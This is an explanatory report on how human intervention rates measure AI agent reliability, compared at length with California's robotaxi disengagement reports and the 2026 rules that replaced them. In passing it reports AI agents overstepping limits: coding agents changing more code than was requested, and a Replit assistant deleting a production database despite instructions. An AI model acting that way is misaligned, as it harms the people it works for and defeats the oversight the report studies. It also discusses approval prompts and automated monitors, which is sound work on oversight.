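# Human intervention rates as a measure of AI agent reliability

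## Interventions on AI agents and why people count them

An intervention rate measures how often people have to step in while an AI agent works, usually per task, per session or per hour. Developers and researchers use it to judge how well an agent copes without help. The rate is harder to interpret than to calculate, because it depends not only on the software but also on what the person overseeing it could see, what the settings required them to approve, and how much they let pass.

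In a hypothetical but ordinary session, a developer is working with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit files and run commands. The job is to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout, which charges shipping twice if a customer changes the delivery address. The agent asks permission to run the shop's tests, and the developer clicks to allow it. The agent corrects the faulty function, then starts to rewrite the rest of the shipping code, which nobody asked for. The developer, who has been half watching, stops it and types that only the double charge needs fixing. The agent undoes the extra changes and finishes.

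In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, 51% of developers reported intervening because an agent changed more than they had requested. More had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), or because it took a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).

### The basic terms

In this report, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses a similar working definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents.

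There is no standard definition of "AI agent". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare definitions from two companies. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while one of Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The difference matters for counting interventions because OpenAI's definition includes independence, so a system that needed help at every step would hardly qualify. Lassiter and Bent also point out that people use the word both for a system that calls a tool and for one that pursues an objective through many steps. Two agents may therefore have very different intervention rates because they were doing different kinds of work.

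The supervisor is the person who watches the agent or answers its requests. In the shop example, the developer both set the task and supervised the agent, but a company can split those jobs between two people.

An intervention is an act by which a person changes, stops, permits or repairs the agent's work after it has begun. The developer's original request therefore doesn't count, but the click that allowed the tests and the stop both do. Many counts are narrower and leave out approval clicks, which would cut the total for this session from two to one.

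Exposure is the amount of work in which an intervention could have occurred, measured in tasks, steps or hours. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the exposure. If a developer gives an agent 50 tasks and stops it 20 times, the rate is 20/50, or 0.4 interventions per task.

Under that definition, exposure includes only time when an intervention could have occurred. If the agent also runs overnight while the developer sleeps, nobody is there to stop it, so those hours are not exposure. Including them would lower the intervention rate per hour without any change in the agent.

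### Arrangements of supervision

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code works roughly this way by default, asking for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The number of approvals then mostly reflects the settings and the length of the job. Even a flawless agent will make thirty requests if it has to run thirty commands. The protection also weakens with use. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

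Alternatively, the supervisor watches the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong. This intervention is a judgment, so it carries more information about the agent than a routine click does. It also requires the supervisor to pay attention and recognize when something has gone wrong. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent.

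When users switch from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed, the number of interruptions can rise even if the agent stays the same. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval more often than new users do, and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes this to new users reviewing each action in advance, so they rarely have reason to interrupt later.

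When a person sees only an agent's finished work, the faults show up later, as rejected or reworked output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an analysis of 600 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes that await review) from agents. The reasons for rejection included misalignment with the task and unwanted features, which are much the same complaints that lead developers to interrupt an agent they are watching. A log of interruptions would not include these rejections.

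*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents more finely, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise affect the work.

The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. It follows one agent, with the same model, tools and research request, through all five user roles. When the user is a consultant, the agent submits its plan for comment, asks which literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. When the user is an approver, the agent shows the plan without inviting comment and asks only for things like login credentials and approval of the report's format. The user acts far less often in the second version,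 though the agent is no more capable. Comparing intervention rates between two products is therefore partly a comparison of their designs, and readers can't separate design from capability using the published rates alone.

### What a success rate leaves out

Evaluators usually give an agent a set of tasks and report the share it completes. When a person works alongside the agent, this share doesn't show how much the person contributed. A task the agent finished after ten corrections counts as a success just like one it finished with none, even though the supervisor might have done the first task faster alone.

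People often intervene when agents work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Success rates have a second weakness, which intervention rates share. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The first is much easier to work with, since people can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. An average also doesn't distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. Similarly, in a plain count of interventions,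 fixing a typo adds as much to the total as stopping the agent just before it wipes a disk.

### Reliability, labor and safety

People may quote an intervention rate to show how reliable an agent is, how much human labor it needs, or how safe it is. An agent can do well on one of these and poorly on another, and a rate that is a tolerable measure of one can be badly misleading about another.

Reliability, in the ordinary sense, is how dependably an agent does its work correctly. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a more exact account from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They ask whether the agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated (consistency), whether it keeps working when a tool fails or a request is reworded (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its results (predictability), and how bad the consequences are when it fails (safety). They argue that all four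 are independent of raw capability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

An intervention rate tracks reliability only to the extent that people notice an agent's errors and step in because of them. People sometimes miss errors, and they sometimes step in for other reasons. Some of the interruptions that Anthropic analyzed came from users who had changed their requirements midway or already had enough help.

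*Confident and Wrong* (2026) compares whether a coding agent submitted a patch (a change meant to fix a reported bug) with whether that patch passed the project's full set of tests. The study ran each model on each task five times. It uses the term "silent semantic failure" for cases where an agent behaves consistently and is consistently wrong. A supervisor who sees the agent work smoothly and submit a patch has little reason to step in, so these failures can leave the intervention rate at zero.

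Greater predictability can raise the intervention rate. An agent that recognizes when it is likely to fail, and stops to ask, is more reliable in Rabanser and colleagues' sense. But each answer it gets counts as an intervention under the broad definition, so its rate will be higher than that of an agent that guesses.

Some researchers use intervention counts to measure labor, which looks like the easiest of the three to measure this way. *Wink* (2026) describes an automated system that corrects a coding agent when it misbehaves. In a live trial, sessions with the system had 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers than sessions without it, and the paper calls that count "a direct measure of human oversight required". That description fits if interventions take about the same effort with and without the system. But a count gives the same weight to a two-second click and an hour of debugging,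 and it leaves out time spent watching an agent that turns out to need no help.

Measuring human labor in hours avoids having to decide what counts as an intervention. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from an organization that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight.

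The connection is loosest for safety, where rare disasters matter most. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data of a running service, despite instructions not to. One such event barely changes an average over thousands of sessions, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate warning. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get a good score.

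Needing human involvement also doesn't make an agent safe. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a risk test for whether an agent can earn money on its own. One agent succeeds unaided, while another fails but would succeed if a user clicked once to approve. The test would rate the second agent as safer, but the two carry similar risks in practice because a user can so easily supply the click.

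Some evidence links less human involvement to worse security. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, used an automated scanner to look for vulnerabilities in the code. Where users relied fully on the agent to write the code, a style known as vibe coding, the scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand added lines, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. The users chose how to work, so differences between projects or people may explain part of the gap. Still, a team that moved to vibe coding could record a drop in human labor while its code became less secure.

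### Why longer tasks raise the stakes

Someone who gives an agent two-minute jobs can check each result and has little need for an intervention rate. Checking gets harder as the jobs get longer. METR tracks this growth with a time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. In April 2026, *SWE-chat* cited METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Code's 50% horizon. This measures human work, and the agent may run for less time. The figure is probably higher now, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress among public models in November.

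At that length, approving every action becomes impractical, and an agent left alone has more chances to make mistakes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. Users also have less attention for each agent when they run several sessions at once, as OpenAI reports its researchers often do. Most everyday runs are still much shorter. In *SWE-chat*, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes, where a turn is the stretch between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

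A 50% horizon also means that half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and a success rate gives no other information about those failures. For someone deciding whether to hand over a day and a half's work, it matters whether a one-sentence correction on the first morning would have rescued a failed attempt or whether all the work had to be discarded. A record of interventions and what each one achieved can help answer that.

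Companies testing self-driving cars kept a similar count years earlier. From 2014 until April 2026, California required them to report disengagements, times when a test car's autonomous mode was switched off because the technology failed or safety required it.

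## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Any company that wanted to test self-driving cars on California's public roads needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Permit holders had to record disengagements and send the DMV a summary by January 1 each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. This applied to cars with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over, and to cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies that didn't file could lose the right to test. In February 2021, the DMV suspended the permit of Kaizr, which had tested on the road without submitting a report, according to the robotics news site The Robot Report.

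### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered deactivations after a technology failure and deactivations when safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, a deactivation also counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. Many takeovers fell outside this definition, such as when a driver took the wheel at the end of a shift to park at the depot.

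For each disengagement, the company stated the type of road, whether a driver was present, and whether the car's system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also had to describe the cause in language a non-technical person could understand. Separately, it listed how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode on public roads each month. Dividing total miles by total disengagements gives miles per disengagement, the figure most people quoted. This is the inverse of an intervention rate, so a higher number looks better.

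The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that the reports left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also left out systems below Level 3 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the car does all of the driving itself under some conditions. Once a company had a deployment permit, which let it charge the public for rides, it didn't have to report disengagements in its commercial service.

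### The last report

The DMV published the last of the annual reports in February 2026. Permit holders had driven over 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, roughly double the total reported a year earlier in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. About 4.19 million of those miles, nearly half, were driverless, with no safety driver who could have intervened, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

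The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took three companies' figures from the DMV's data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages total about 4.7 million, close to the 9 million minus the driverless miles, so they probably cover only cars with safety drivers.

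Zoox's cars went about three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, but this doesn't show that Zoox's software was better. The California DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The two companies may have driven on different roads and told their drivers to take over in different circumstances. Zoox also had only 20 disengagements, and ten more would have cut its average to about 40,000 miles.

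Waymo's disengagement figures don't include its commercial passenger service. The company, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly. A company whose software already drives passengers without help has good reason to put its safety drivers where the software is less proven, such as in new areas or on new versions. That would make Waymo's supervised miles harder than its typical miles, and its disengagement figure worse.

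Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, which was criticizing Uber's ballot measure on legal liability, took the drop as a sign that the technology wasn't ready for Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber. That may be right, but the figure could also have fallen because Nuro moved to harder streets or its drivers were more cautious.

### What researchers found in the data

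*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, in which the car detects a failure or danger and hands over control, from active ones, in which the car detects no problem but the driver steps in. Most of California's disengagements were active. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (*Vehicles*, 2025) summarizes two large analyses. Boggs and colleagues found that human drivers initiated 75% of the 159,840 disengagements that 36 companies reported between September 2014 and November 2018. Khan, LeMaster and Najm found that drivers initiated 86% of 5,731 disengagements from 2022 and 2023.

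Safety drivers initiated a larger share of disengagements in the later period, though one might expect their share to fall as cars got better at detecting situations they couldn't handle. The share also varied erratically at Waymo, where the system initiated about 14 disengagements in 2019, 35 in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 4 in 2022 for every 100 that safety drivers initiated. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* gives two possible reasons for the 2022 drop, better software and new instructions to safety drivers, which the counts can't distinguish.

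Boggs and colleagues also sorted the disengagements by cause. Planning errors, in which the car chose a poor maneuver, accounted for 35%. Hardware and software faults made up 26%, and perception errors, in which the car misread its surroundings, made up 21%. The environment and other road users accounted for 12%, and faults in controlling the vehicle for 7%. Khan and colleagues used the same categories for the later data and found that hardware and software faults still made up 26%, while planning errors had dropped to 21%.

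Disengagements per mile fell over time. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Banerjee and colleagues, who found that the rate fell over three years as cumulative mileage grew, but still missed the manufacturers' own targets. The *Vehicles* paper followed twelve companies from 2015 to 2022 and found that the average distance between disengagements grew by about 1,100 kilometers a year. It concludes that reporting inconsistencies alone can't explain the improvement. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the companies' internal reporting policies are unknown, as the paper acknowledges.

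Pooling the companies' data creates another problem because Apple reported 83,423 of the 100,018 disengagements in that sample, so any statistic that gives each disengagement equal weight will mostly describe Apple. Apple's disengagements came from 274 vehicles, while Waymo reported 1,181 from 1,978 vehicles. We can't tell from the totals whether Apple's cars were far worse than everyone else's or Apple counted far more kinds of event. The earlier analysis by Boggs and colleagues may have the same problem, since Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) remarked that Apple's number already stood out in the 2018 reports.

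The number of crashes that takeovers prevented is harder to establish. Fortune (2016) described Google's attempt to estimate it for an early report. Google's drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times. The company simulated each event to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover, and concluded that the driver had prevented contact with another object in 13 cases. Google's software would have been at fault in ten of those. These figures suggest that about four in five safety takeovers prevented no collision, though that depends on the accuracy of Google's simulator.

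Sinha and colleagues modeled the severity of crashes in California's data from 2014 to 2019. They cautioned that a fall in automated disengagements doesn't necessarily mean better safety, according to the summary in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*. Other researchers studied drivers and the conditions of a takeover, which the disengagement rate doesn't measure. Favarò and colleagues found that speed, traffic complexity and the driver's behavior affect how well a takeover goes. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers' reaction times were correlated with the miles driven and the frequency of disengagements.

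### Who decided what counted

Companies had to report a takeover only if safe operation required it, and they judged this for their own cars. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that the rule let each company determine what a disengagement was. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then funded, announced that it had averaged one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020. That figure covered only the takeovers Cruise considered reportable, and outsiders could not see how many others it had left out.

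The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the former rule as requiring companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The legal text was narrower and covered only technology failures and deactivations needed for safety. If even the DMV could read its own rule so broadly, companies could easily have interpreted it differently from one another.

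Companies typically told their safety drivers to disengage whenever they had doubts, according to 4brad's blog post *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, but what counted as a doubt varied between drivers and companies. A company could therefore improve its disengagement rate by telling drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous without changing the software. Zhao and colleagues warn that publishing the rate creates an incentive to improve the number instead of safety, though they don't cite a company that did so.

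The choice of roads can matter just as much. Suppose two companies run identical software that needs a takeover once every 20,000 miles on highways and once every 1,000 miles on city streets. Each drives 100,000 miles. The first drives 80,000 of them on highways and the rest in the city, and has 24 disengagements, or one per 4,167 miles. The second drives 80,000 in the city and the rest on highways, and has 81 disengagements, or one per 1,235 miles, so the first company appears to be more than three times as good.

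California's reports didn't contain enough information to correct for this. Companies had to give the type of road for each disengagement, but they reported their miles only by vehicle and month. A reader could count the disengagements on city streets but couldn't tell how many miles the cars had driven there.

Companies also objected to the reports. Google stressed that its goal in testing was to learn about the software, not to minimize disengagements, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*. It set up its cars to hand over control readily so that engineers could study those moments. Testing this way would teach a company more but make its disengagement figures look worse. Cruise and Waymo were among the many companies that called the reports misleading, as The Robot Report noted in 2021. But companies also publicized flattering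 figures. Cruise published its 2020 average in a blog post, adding that the average had exceeded 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of the year.

### Why a falling rate may not mean a safer car

Using the same definitions and testing on the same roads would fix many of these problems. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate would still not be a safety indicator, because it depends on both the car and its driver.

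Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, perhaps because they don't trust the car with an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. These false positives make the car look worse than it is. Drivers also miss dangerous situations that the car has missed too, and when by luck nothing happens, these false negatives go unreported and make the car look better than it is.

The trend in the rate might still be informative if drivers always made the same proportion of errors, but Zhao and colleagues expect that proportion to change as the software improves. A driver who has watched a car perform well for weeks is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, and so is less ready to act when something goes wrong.

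An invented example shows how a falling disengagement rate could mislead. A car gets into 20 dangerous situations per 100,000 miles, and its driver catches 19. After an update there are 10 such situations over the same distance, but the driver has relaxed and catches 6. Reported disengagements fall from 19 to 6, which looks like a threefold improvement, but the number of dangerous situations the driver misses rises from 1 to 4.

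They also object to a company estimating how safe its car is now by extending a curve fitted to several years of falling disengagement rates. The rate can fall over many software updates even if some of them made the car worse, and the latest update may be one of those. The estimate won't reflect this until new failures occur, and by then the car may be on public roads without a driver.

Zhao and colleagues object to using the disengagement rate to decide whether a car is safe enough, but they see other uses for the data. They regard many disengagements as near misses, which engineers can study to find and correct flaws before they cause accidents. They also used 51 months of Waymo's reports to predict future disengagements, and they consider such predictions useful for planning tests.

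### What the reports did provide

Claims Journal (2020) described the disengagement reports as a selective snapshot, but also as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. The law required weak performers to publish as well as strong ones, which voluntary announcements would probably not have achieved. The reports also gave researchers a record of what caused disengagements at dozens of competing companies, which Boggs and colleagues used to identify planning errors as the largest category.

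A company's own history was more informative than its rank among companies. In early 2018, The Robot Report put Zoox at one disengagement per 160 miles. By 2025 the figure was one per 60,682 miles, an almost 380-fold increase. Zoox may have changed its routes, its instructions to drivers or its reading of the rule over those years, and each of these could have changed the figure severalfold. They are very unlikely to explain the whole increase, so the software almost certainly improved a great deal.

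Waymo's history shows the limits of this method. In 2018 it reported that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000, according to Robohub. Its figure for 2025 was 19,234, less than double the 2018 figure, although by then it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The modest increase probably reflects a change in the test drivers' job rather than slow progress, since the driving that the software had mastered had moved into the commercial service.

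### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 kept disengagement reporting. The industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding it, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Companies argued that disengagements had little connection with safety and said they relied on more direct indicators, such as collision rates compared with those of human drivers. The DMV accepted the argument and removed the requirement.

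The DMV announced the new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and they took effect the same day, April 28, 2026. They replace disengagement reports with reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled. Crash reports now cover every type of permit, and police officers can issue notices when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting for test vehicles starts on August 26, and the first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles are due by September 30.

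Companies must report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. This removes most of Zhao and colleagues' false positives, since a nervous driver's precautionary takeover no longer counts. Companies must report a failure whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, so they can't use a reconstruction like Google's to leave it out. They must also give the coordinates of each failure, which are far more precise than "street" or "highway".

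The company still decides whether a malfunction occurred, and the new definition may be harder to apply than the old one. Suppose a car's sensors are all working but it misjudges a cyclist's path, and the driver brakes. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the takeover, but under the new one a company could argue that the software made a bad choice without malfunctioning. The definition includes "degraded" performance, which might cover the case. If companies read it narrowly, many planning errors, the largest category in the data up to 2018, will disappear from the record. Failures that the driver doesn't notice will still go unreported.

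Companies must report each time a driverless car is immobilized, meaning that it stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. They must state how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railroad tracks. This requirement fills the largest gap in the old reports because it covers commercial robotaxis as well as test cars. Reporting also depends less on a company's judgment, since other people can see a car blocking a lane.

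A car that blocks the road for a long time doesn't clearly meet the definition if it sets off again by itself, or after advice from a remote assistant who doesn't drive it. The reporting requirements make this more confusing because they list a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving an immobilized car. When a power outage in San Francisco darkened traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The cars ultimately completed their trips, so the definition might miss these stops.

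Companies with testing permits must report hard braking by a car in autonomous mode. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

This is the only new measure of the car's driving that doesn't depend on a person stepping in or on a company's view of what safety required. The car's instruments record the event, so an inattentive driver can't lower the count, and the measure can capture some near misses that never became disengagements. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, and a car that should have braked and didn't will produce no report unless it crashes. The rule also excludes slower city streets, where cars meet many of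 the pedestrians who make urban driving difficult. The California DMV narrowed the rule to faster roads after companies warned that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public, reasoning that unexpected braking carries a greater risk of collision on those roads.

Companies must now report mileage for commercial service as well as for testing, with separate totals for test cars with and without a safety driver. For the first time, anyone with the data can calculate how often a commercial fleet's cars get stuck per mile. The reports still don't divide miles by type of road, so these rates can't be adjusted for how difficult the routes are. The problem is worse for hard braking, because only events on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more count, while the mileage covers all public roads. A company that does 90% of its driving on 25-mile-per-hour streets could report very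 few hard-braking events per mile even if its cars often brake hard.

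## What counts as an intervention

Developers of AI agents have no common definition of an intervention, so each decides which human acts to count. Two companies could log the same session and report totals that differ by a factor of ten, both correct under their own rules. California's self-driving car companies had a legal definition of a disengagement, though they could interpret it differently.

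### Sorting interventions

It helps to ask who started the intervention, when it came, what the person did, and why.

Interventions differ in who or what starts them. A person starts an interruption by stopping the agent mid-task. The agent starts a clarification request by pausing to ask a question. A fixed rule triggers an approval prompt for every command of a certain type, however routine. Lassiter and Bent reproduce an OECD scale that makes a similar distinction. It calls a system "human-in-the-loop" if it proceeds only with a person's approval, and "human-on-the-loop" if it acts unless a person steps in.

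The timing of an intervention affects how much it can achieve. Refusing a command before it runs takes a little time, but stopping an agent halfway may leave files half changed, and a later repair has to deal with whatever the mistake has already caused. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build and evaluate agents, contrasts low-risk actions such as looking something up with irreversible ones such as payments. Intervening after a payment may be too late.

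A person can intervene by approving an action, supplying information, correcting the work, stopping it, taking over, or undoing what the agent did. Of these, only taking over means that the person does the work instead of the agent.

The reason for an intervention is the hardest thing to establish, because a log records that someone pressed stop but usually not why. The agent may have made an error or lacked information. The person may have changed their mind, as some users in Anthropic's data had, or grown impatient with a slow run.

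### One session, several totals

In a hypothetical session, a developer asks a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout. The agent's settings trigger 40 approval prompts. The developer approves 38 and refuses two, one for a command that would have deleted the shop's test data and one for installing software the job doesn't need. The agent also asks three questions: whether a customer may use a code twice, whether discounts apply to shipping, and which database is the test copy.

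The developer also interrupts twice, first because the agent has been taking the discount off after tax when the request said to do it before tax, and later to have codes expire, which the request hadn't mentioned. The next day a customer's code fails because it was typed in lower case, so the developer reverses the faulty change and has the agent redo it.

| Event | Number | Started by | When | What the person did | Why |
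|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt allowed | 38 | Fixed rule | Before | Permitted | Settings required it |
| Prompt refused | 2 | Fixed rule | Before | Stopped | Agent error |
| Clarification request | 3 | Agent | During | Informed | Missing information |
| Interruption over tax | 1 | Person | During | Corrected | Agent error |
| Interruption over expiry | 1 | Person | During | Informed | Changed wishes |
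| Repair | 1 | Person | After | Undid | Agent error |

The session has 46 interventions if everything counts. It has 4 if only corrections count, meaning the two refusals, the interruption over tax and the repair. It has 2 if only interruptions count, and none if only takeovers count, because the developer wrote none of the code.

Changing the agent's permissions can also affect these totals differently. If the developer lets the agent run the shop's tests without asking, the number of prompts might fall from 40 to 10, still including those for the two bad commands. The broadest count would then drop from 46 to 16, while the number of corrections would stay at 4. A company that published only the broad count could report a 65% improvement when only a permission setting had changed.

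### Two published definitions

Xu defines the human intervention rate as how often a supervisor must step in, and gives manual approval, correction and rollback as examples. In the discount-code session, this definition covers 42 events: the 40 answered prompts, the interruption over tax and the repair. It seems to exclude the three questions and the change of requirements. Excluding questions fits the rest of the survey, which lists asking for clarification as one of an agent's standard actions, alongside searching and executing.

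Forty of those 42 events are prompts, so a rate calculated this way mostly reflects the permission settings. Xu's formula is also ambiguous because it averages a quantity called h over all tasks without defining it. The survey uses similar symbols for yes-or-no outcomes, so h probably records whether a task had any intervention at all. If so, the discount-code session scores the same as a session with a single approval click.

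Lassiter and Bent repeat Xu's definition and, like Xu, list the rate as a safety metric, next to the rate of policy violations. This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that a lower intervention rate means a safer agent. The quickest way to lower the rate is to remove approval prompts, but those prompts can catch problems, as the two refusals in the invented session show.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that design and test molecules, proposes a narrower measure, which divides the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A gate is an intervention that the ordinary workflow can't continue without. Monitoring, inspecting results afterwards, emergency stops and setting the initial constraints don't count if the agent could proceed without them. Consequential decisions include changing the candidate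 molecule, the hypothesis or the plan, but not repairing a syntax error.

Li and colleagues use human approval gates to rank agents by autonomy. AutoLabs, for example, writes and corrects its own procedures for laboratory equipment, but a person must verify each procedure before the equipment runs it. They therefore place AutoLabs at the second of their four levels. The third level requires an agent to carry out physical experiments without such a gate in ordinary operation.

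In the discount-code session, the approval prompts are gates, and so is any question the agent needed answered before it could proceed. The interruptions and the repair are not gates. If the session contained ten consequential decisions, 40 prompts would give a ratio of 4, which makes little sense as the share of decisions that needed a person. The ratio works better if it counts only gates on consequential decisions. If five of the ten decisions had one, the ratio would be 0.5.

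This ratio measures who has the authority to decide, not how well the agent decides. An agent gets the same ratio whether all its proposals are accepted or all are rejected. A laboratory could report a ratio of zero even if its staff hit the emergency stop every day. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluations also record unsafe episodes, blocked actions and human interventions.

### Hard cases

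Counting every question an agent asks as a failure would penalize an ability that developers want. Xu notes that a robot given an ambiguous instruction may pursue the wrong objective unless it asks for clarification. Morris and colleagues, whose work Lassiter and Bent summarize, treat knowing when to ask as a prerequisite for general intelligence.

But some questions show a weakness in the agent. In the discount-code session, the request didn't specify whether a customer could use a code twice, so the agent had reason to ask. If the project's notes named the test database, though, the agent should have looked there instead of asking. In that case, a reliability count should include only the database question, while a labor count should include all three because the developer had to answer them.

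A follow-up instruction is a correction if the agent's work didn't meet the instructions it had at the time. Otherwise, it is a new request. The developer's remark about tax was a correction because the agent had departed from the original request. The remark about expiry dates was a new request because the original didn't mention them.

This test gives no clear answer when people leave their expectations unstated. Someone who asks for discount codes probably assumes that a code can't push the price below zero, but may not say so. If the agent allows negative prices, most developers would call a request to fix that a correction. They would disagree more about a request for a friendlier error message. A study that counts corrections should have two people classify such messages independently and report how often they agree. It should also specify whether a message that corrects three mistakes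 counts as one intervention or three.

A log that closes when the session ends misses repairs made after delivery, such as the fix for the lower-case bug. Counting these repairs requires a cutoff, because a fault may surface a day or a year later. Without a cutoff, recent sessions will look better than old ones because people have had less time to find their faults.

The count also depends on how the developer makes the repair. If the developer rewrites the code by hand, the session includes a takeover. If the developer instead opens a new session and asks the agent to fix the bug, the software may log this as a new task that needed no intervention. The agent's mistake would then lower its intervention rate, because it adds a task but no intervention.

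**A block by an automated monitor.** Suppose the company replaces its approval prompts with a program that checks each command and makes the same choices as the developer, allowing 38 and blocking two. No person acts, so the program's decisions aren't interventions in this report's sense. Li and colleagues also list blocked or escalated actions separately from human interventions. The broad count falls from 46 to 6 and the number of human corrections from 4 to 2, even though the agent attempted the same two bad commands.

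An automated monitor that blocks an agent's commands reduces the human labor of supervising it. A measure of reliability should still count those blocks, because otherwise the agent will look more reliable than it would be without the monitor. If the monitor refers a command to a person instead of blocking it, the person's decision counts as a human intervention.

### Remote assistance to robotaxis

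A robotaxi without a safety driver still gets help from people in an office. The car stays in autonomous mode while it gets their advice, so this help doesn't count as a disengagement under California's former definition.

The industry distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle, from remote driving, in which the person controls it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how the driverless-truck company Aurora applies this distinction. Its staff can offer information or advice when a truck sends a request, for instance at an unusual road closure. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it is meant to make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

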